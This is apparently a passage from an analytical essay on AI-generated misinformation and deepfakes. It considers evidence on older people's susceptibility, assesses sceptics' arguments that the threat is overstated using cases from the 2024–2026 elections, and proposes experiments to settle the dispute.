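Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky tested corrections of common myths in a 2017 paper on the role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information. After a correction, people over 65 were worse at continuing to believe that a myth was false. More detailed explanations helped corrections last, which suggests that a one- or two-word label may be a poor choice for older users.

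*One Dose Is Not Enough* reports that corrective information about COVID-19 was less effective when misinformation followed it. This would disadvantage older people more if their feeds contain more false material, because repetition would make a false claim more familiar while the correction faded. However, the paper describes the evidence linking age to misinformation as conflicting. It cites research on five countries, and in four of them age had little to do with whether people believed false claims about the virus.

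Clark and Lewandowsky, and later Spearing and colleagues, questioned viewers of deepfakes only once, so their experiments can't show whether the effect of a warning fades faster in older people. People may remember a striking video more easily than a written myth, but they may also better remember learning that it was fake.

### Age or generation

Almost all these studies compare people of different ages at one time, so they can't distinguish the effects of aging from those of belonging to a particular generation. CU Boulder's account of Ramos and Van Boven's research states that people become more partisan as they get older. But the researchers did not follow anyone over time, so their older participants may have been just as partisan at 30.

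People who were 57 in 2016 belonged to an age group that shared about a third as many fake news articles as the over-65s, and they are now 67. If the gap in 2016 was due to a generation that came late to the internet, the average for over-65s should fall as these people replace those born earlier. If it was due to ageing, they will have started to share more themselves.

Repeating the 2016 study would not settle this, because Facebook has changed too. Guess and Nagler warned a few years later that the pattern might no longer hold, partly because the platform had tried to reduce false news. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare them with others who reached the same age earlier or later.

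There is only limited evidence about why accuracy falls with age. In the portrait test, accuracy was almost the same for people in their 20s and 30s, then dropped to 80.5% for those in their 40s and 71.8% for those in their 50s. In the Florida research on news, only the oldest people did worse. Memory decline late in life could explain the Florida result but not a drop that starts in the 40s. Less experience with AI might explain that drop, but in Kim and Kim's analysis of phone users, how often people encountered AI accounted for only about 5% of the link between age and accuracy. Confidence accounted for more, but participants reported it after the test, so finding the portraits difficult may have made them less confident.

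Kim and Kim also found that women scored lower than men by about 8 points in their 50s and 16 points in their 60s, with no such gap at younger ages. They found this only among phone users, but had few older computer users to compare. Ageing eyesight would not obviously affect women so much more than men. Women of that generation may have had less experience with digital technology at work, or the test may have attracted different kinds of men and women at different ages.

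### What older people see in their own feeds

None of these researchers observed the synthetic media that older people saw in their own feeds and then measured what they believed about the events shown. Guess and colleagues had people's posts but not their feeds. Lyons and colleagues had browsing records, which miss most of what a person scrolls past on Facebook. Kim and Kim chose the portraits themselves, and Miskolczi had only comments.

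Researchers could fill this gap by asking people of different ages to record their feeds for several weeks, then identifying the synthetic items and asking participants about the events in them. They would also have to ask about real events, since some older people may protect themselves from fakes by believing very little. And they would need to know what else participants had seen and heard. A woman of 78 who wrongly believes that a bridge has collapsed may have got the idea from an AI-generated video, an old video of another bridge, or a neighbour.

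## The argument that the concern is overstated

A false belief about a bridge can come from an old video or a neighbour as easily as from AI, and some researchers think this is a reason to worry less about AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, renewed the argument after two years of elections in which the predicted disaster had not come. Their case has five main premises:

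1. Demand for misinformation, not supply, limits how much of it people consume.
2. Realism adds little, because crude fakes already work.
3. Reaching people is harder than making content.
4. Mass persuasion rarely works.
5. Most misinformation reaches a minority who already lean towards believing it.

Each premise gives a reason to worry less about a different harm. If mass persuasion rarely works, fakes are unlikely to change election results even in a country where everyone sees them every day, but they could still mislead people there about recent events.

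### Demand and supply

More misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if they couldn't find enough before. Simon, Altay and Mercier see no sign of a shortage. Falsehoods are free and plentiful online, yet the average user consumes very few. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that people's reasons for believing them matter more than the supply. New falsehoods also have to compete for limited attention.

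Limited attention restricts how many clips people watch, but not how many of those clips are synthetic. Someone with time for 100 clips a day might see two or twenty AI-generated ones, depending on what others upload and what the platform recommends. People can also see false clips without wanting misinformation. AI slop accounts post things many people enjoy, such as explosions, and someone who lingers on a clip of an explosion may be shown a false clip about a war as a result.

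Breaking news can also create a real shortage of images. When US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, many people wanted pictures of an operation that few cameras can have recorded, and AI-generated images spread almost immediately. Simon, Altay and Mercier would probably reply that other material could have met the demand, since they think the exact content of a falsehood matters less than the broad story it supports. That seems right for the Nepal disaster, where real footage of other floods stood in, but wrong for a particular politician's confession to a crime, because there is no real footage of one to reuse.

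### Realism

Forgers have been able to make convincing pictures with Photoshop for decades. Simon, Altay and Mercier suggest that when forgers don't bother, it may be because a more polished fake would be less appealing or seem less authentic.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2024 elections. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some were parodies, and others were attempts to improve campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

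In the other 39 cases, four of them financial scams, someone did intend to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes (those made without AI) about the 2024 US election were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

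The estimate is convincing for single items but less informative about bulk production. Without AI, making a separate version of a video for each of 500 towns would cost $100,000, at $200 per version. Hiring an actor also takes time, which matters in the hours after a disaster, and the actor may tell others about the video. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed.

Fact-checkers may also find cheap fakes easier to expose, because many are edited from an original. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi in which an editor cut the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Anyone who finds the full speech can check what he said, but a clip generated entirely by AI has no original to find, and chatbots may not help identify it. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the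 US Midterms*, reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

The experiments on persuasion mostly support the sceptics. Barari and colleagues found that people believed an invented scandal about equally whether it was presented as video, audio or text, and in Dan's experiment cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes.

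Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that AI can improve reliable news as well as falsehoods, and that people see far more reliable news. Suppose a reader reads 50 reliable reports for every false one. If AI makes reliable reports 1% more appealing and she reads 1% more of them, false reports would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as many extra readings. The researchers conclude that AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

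An accurate report about the budget does not correct a false belief about a flood, so it is wrong to assume that each extra true report cancels out an extra false one. AI image generation also helps forgers more than newspapers, because a forger can generate a photograph of any flood, and a newspaper cannot do the same without committing forgery itself.

### Reaching an audience

AI makes a video cheaper to produce but doesn't give it an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations, and Simon, Altay and Mercier agree.

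Recommendation feeds weaken this premise, because they can show a stranger's clip to millions of people without the creator paying for it. People can therefore gain reach by making hundreds of variations, since only one has to catch on. Making variations can also defeat moderation. The Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that people can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get through.

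AI can also help propagandists reach the audiences of legitimate news outlets. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists. They had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and the writing was good enough that legitimate outlets published some of it. The stories were text, and nobody has shown how many readers believed them. But the operatives used AI to get past editors, which is a distribution problem.

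### Persuasion

The 2024 US elections cost more than $15 billion, but the research that Simon and Altay review suggests that much of this money changed few votes. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another experiment, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters caused only small changes in turnout. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

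This premise has the best evidence behind it, because these researchers randomised what people saw in ordinary life. But the evidence is mostly about votes and opinions of candidates. Simon and Altay also note that people adjust their beliefs slightly towards new information, and that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs while hardly changing how people feel about politicians. If a correction can change what someone believes about an event without changing her vote, a lie presumably can too, and she and her neighbours would then have one fewer fact in common.

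A convincing fake news clip also differs from a political advertisement because it appears to be evidence. Viewers usually know that an advertisement comes from someone who wants their vote, and can discount it accordingly.

Some newer research suggests that AI can persuade voters through conversation. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a study in *Nature* in which chatbots moved people towards a candidate more effectively than video or television ads. However, a chatbot, unlike a clip in a feed, can answer a voter's objections one by one. Few Americans seem to have had such conversations about the 2026 midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the election.

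### Who sees misinformation

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and inflammatory content the average person sees, how far algorithms are to blame for exposure, and how far social media causes wider problems such as polarisation. In the research they review, exposure is low on average and concentrated among a fringe of people with strong motives to seek such content out.

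Posts can reach many people and still be a small share of what those people see. Facebook estimated that posts from a Russian troll operation might have reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 election, but those posts made up about 0.004% of the content in news feeds.

Much of this research measured exposure by counting links or visits to websites on lists of unreliable publishers, as Guess and colleagues did for sharing in 2016. This method would miss a synthetic clip uploaded directly to TikTok, because the clip doesn't link to any such site. Recommended clips may also reach people who never sought them out. Exposure to synthetic video may still be concentrated among a few users, but the older studies can't establish that, and nobody outside the platforms knows how evenly synthetic media are spread.

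Kapoor and Narayanan argue that successful misinformation mainly reaches people who already agree with its message. Even if this is true, it is more reassuring about elections than about shared reality. The Atlantic Council (2024) makes a similar point about a crudely edited video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. The video spread quickly without AI, perhaps because deceptive content is better at getting people to repeat what they already believe than at changing their minds.

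But reinforcing existing beliefs can push groups apart. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60% of one party's voters and 20% of the other's believe that a governor ordered police to fire on a crowd. If a fake reaches only the first party and raises belief there to 70%, the average across both parties rises only from 40% to 45%, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. The fake may change no votes, since the people it reached already disliked the governor.

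Budak and colleagues want platforms to be accountable for the exposure of the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest among them.

### Which premises have aged

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier gave examples of AI tools that generated text, images and sound, but none that generated video. Their evidence on how much misinformation people consume came mainly from research published between 2019 and 2022. The support for their premises about demand and concentrated exposure therefore comes largely from before realistic synthetic video became cheap, and partly from before short-video feeds became so important.

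Some of the evidence behind the premise about realism is out of date. Experiments from 2020 can't show how persuasive a 2026 deepfake would be, and the 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed came before generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. But real recordings with false captions are already realistic, and they still account for most of the visual falsehoods that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X. Better generators can't produce anything more realistic than a real recording; they can only add scenes that nobody filmed.

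The evidence on persuasion has probably aged least. It depends mostly on voters' long-standing loyalties, which a better video generator doesn't alter.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere. In a country with one trusted broadcaster, or none, a fake may not be corrected quickly.

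### Elections since 2024

According to *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), AI-generated disinformation in 2024 was rarer and less effective than many had expected. Journalists and officials quickly exposed the best-known deceptions, including a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Some prominent uses of AI weren't deceptive. In Indonesia, for example, the party Golkar posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, a dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024).

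There were reasons to think this might not last. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that fakes in 2024 often had visible flaws, such as extra fingers, and that campaign operatives feared a public backlash if they used AI.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ seemed to show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She still won with about 63% of the vote, but that doesn't show the clip had no effect. If it had kept one in twenty of her supporters at home, her share would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The clip also didn't need to change anyone's opinion of Connolly, because a voter who still admired her could stay at home believing she had withdrawn.

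Before the Dutch parliamentary election the same month, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom ran a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, who led the joint Labour and Green list. Wilders apologised after the press exposed them. Timmermans's list and Wilders's party both lost seats in the election. Neither loss is good evidence of whether the images worked or backfired, because so much else happened in the campaign.

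The US midterms of November 2026 were a much bigger test. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads that campaigns and their allies had made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the count had reached 220 by October, with the ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, gives that higher total and says that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

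The $187 million is a large sum, but it was less than 3% of all advertising for the cycle, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at over $7 billion by late October. The researchers who count AI ads say they miss some. Not all the ads were deceptive, since some were obvious cartoons. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

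James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets of AI-generated political ads. In one lifelike ad described by PolitiFact, he seemed to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurried her children past him. Talarico won. Javaid (2026) concluded in an assessment for NPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads had not swayed voters. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

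The midterms confirm part of the sceptics' argument, since the side that used AI far more did badly. But they don't show that the ads had no effect. Republicans might have lost by more without them, or the ads might have hurt the party, as Democrats had hoped. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes how Talarico made the ads an issue by walking among television sets that were playing them, and labelled another ad "Made by humans, not AI". Campaigns also chose where to run AI ads, so comparing races with and without them would not isolate their effect. A campaign could have measured the effect by showing the ads in randomly chosen areas and polling voters inside and outside them.

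As in 2024, no clear case emerged of synthetic media deciding a major election, but the amount of AI material and campaigns' willingness to use it openly had changed.

### From one fake to public opinion

A fake that deceives many people may still barely move public opinion. Suppose 20% of adults see a fake about a politician, 40% of those who see it believe it, and believing it lowers their opinion of him by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If nobody else's opinion changes, the average opinion of him among all adults falls by 0.024 points.

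0.20 × 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.024

Average opinion falls by 0.024 points, equivalent to about one adult in 42 moving down one step. Even this may be too high for most fakes. The fabricated Iran war clip with 12 million views would have reached under 5% of American adults even if each view had come from a different American. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, the share of people deceived was only about 15 percentage points higher for the fakes than for the openly performed skit. Using 5% for reach and 15% for deception, instead of 20% and 40%, gives an average shift of about 0.002 points.

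However, the calculation assumes that only people who believe a fake change their minds, and there is evidence against that. In Weikmann and colleagues' experiment, the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen lowered ratings of her integrity by an average of 0.52 points among everyone who saw it, although viewers found it less credible than the genuine post. If 20% of adults saw such a clip and reacted the same way, the average rating among all adults would fall by 0.104 points, over four times the original figure. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor likewise says that bad feelings about a public figure can persist in people who know a campaign ad is synthetic.

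Repeated fakes could also add up, depending on how quickly their effects fade. Suppose a new fake appears every week for ten weeks, each with an initial effect of 0.024 points. If nothing fades, the total reaches 0.24 points. If half of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off just below 0.05. Hameleers and colleagues found that most of the damage to well-known politicians had faded within a week, which suggests a total nearer the lower figure, at least for politicians voters hear plenty of other news about.

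The calculation also leaves out people who come to doubt something real. In the example, 8% of adults believe the fake. Suppose news coverage of the fake reaches 60% of adults and leads one in ten of them to doubt a genuine recording, which is about the effect that the warnings had in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments. Another 6% of adults would then be misled, even if they never saw the fake. The real number would probably be lower, because the warning in those experiments appeared directly above the video.

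Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that the liar's dividend doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a genuine recording of him boasting about groping women, before convincing deepfakes were common. They think the success of a denial depends more on partisanship and trust in the speaker than on what the technology can do. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues give this view some support, since a plain denial did not do significantly worse than a claim of misinformation. But an increase in doubt could harm shared reality even if no politician exploited it.

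Averages also hide harm to a few people. The same shift of 0.024 points would result if one adult in 250 moved six points, from one end of the scale to the other, and nobody else moved. In a country of 50 million adults, that would be 200,000 people who now loathe someone they used to admire, and only one of them would need to act for that person to be attacked. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the reason, though he doesn't say how large a part.

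Finally, a tiny average effect can matter in a close election. Suppose one in fifty of the 8% who believe the fake switches from the politician to his main rival. That is 0.16% of voters, but the margin changes by 0.32 percentage points because each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. In the Dutch election of 2025, the liberal party D66 finished ahead of Wilders's party by about 0.3 points. Most elections aren't that close, and forgers can't easily predict which ones will be. Fakes from opposing sides may also cancel out.

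### Whether alarm does harm

Sceptics think that warnings about AI are exaggerated and can do damage. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that excessive alarm may reduce trust in accurate news and in the institutions that produce it, and distract from harms such as non-consensual pornography and scams. Simon and Altay add that it could lower satisfaction with democracy and lead to poor policy. They would prefer more attention to older threats, including attempts to disenfranchise voters and intimidate election officials.

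The alarm is widespread. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Simon and Altay suspect that much of this alarm comes from the "third-person effect", the common belief that other people are more easily influenced than oneself. Xue and colleagues' participants similarly ranked themselves well above average at spotting AI.

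The experiments on warnings give the claim some support, because people who read about deepfakes became more likely to call a genuine video fake. But Thorson's reminder about misinformation raised trust in print news, and readers who took the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz visited the newspaper more often even though they trusted it slightly less. A warning may do less harm if it also reminds people where to find reliable information.

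The sceptics' claim that mass persuasion rarely works is also hard to reconcile with their claim that warnings about AI have persuaded so many people and damaged their trust. The best explanation is probably that the warnings come repeatedly from sources people already trust and don't ask anyone to give up a political loyalty, whereas many fakes come from strangers and attack a politician the viewer supports. But that explanation also implies that a fake could persuade people if a trusted source repeated it and it didn't threaten their loyalties, as with a false report of a dam failure shared by a neighbour.

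Researchers also cannot easily separate harm caused by alarm about synthetic media from harm caused by the media itself. Someone might dismiss a real video because an exaggerated article misled her, or because she learned to distrust videos, perhaps too much, after seeing several convincing fakes in her own feed. A contributor to NPR's review of 2024 described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up". If that is right, better reporting would help with only part of the problem.

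### What would prove each side wrong

Election results will not settle the dispute, because sceptics can cite every election without an obvious upset, while those who are worried can cite every narrow defeat of a candidate targeted with deepfakes.

A field experiment would be a fairer test. With a platform's help, researchers could remove most synthetic media from the feeds of randomly chosen users for several months, then ask all participants about recent events, show them genuine recordings and compare the answers of rival political groups. The sceptics would be wrong if users with ordinary feeds held clearly more false beliefs, rejected more genuine recordings or disagreed more across party lines, and these differences were still there weeks later. The platform's records alone could disprove their premise that exposure is concentrated, if they showed that people with no interest in politics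 regularly saw false synthetic clips about public events.

The concern would be wrong if the two groups gave nearly the same answers, even where feeds contained a lot of synthetic media and even just after a war or disaster had begun. Showing this would take a very large experiment. If opinions typically varied by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, researchers would need about 60,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.024 points. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on what size of effect is too small to matter, and that threshold might be far lower for votes in a close election than for opinions of a politician.

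The experiment would miss any loss of trust in genuine footage that comes from hearing about deepfakes, because users with cleaned feeds would still hear about them from friends and newspapers. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and ask whether they still believe genuine footage from the outlets they trust. If belief in such footage stayed steady while synthetic media became more common, Rini's fear that recordings will lose their special authority would look mistaken. If it fell even among people who rarely saw fakes, the sceptics could attribute the fall to alarm about deepfakes, but they could no longer say that little had changed.
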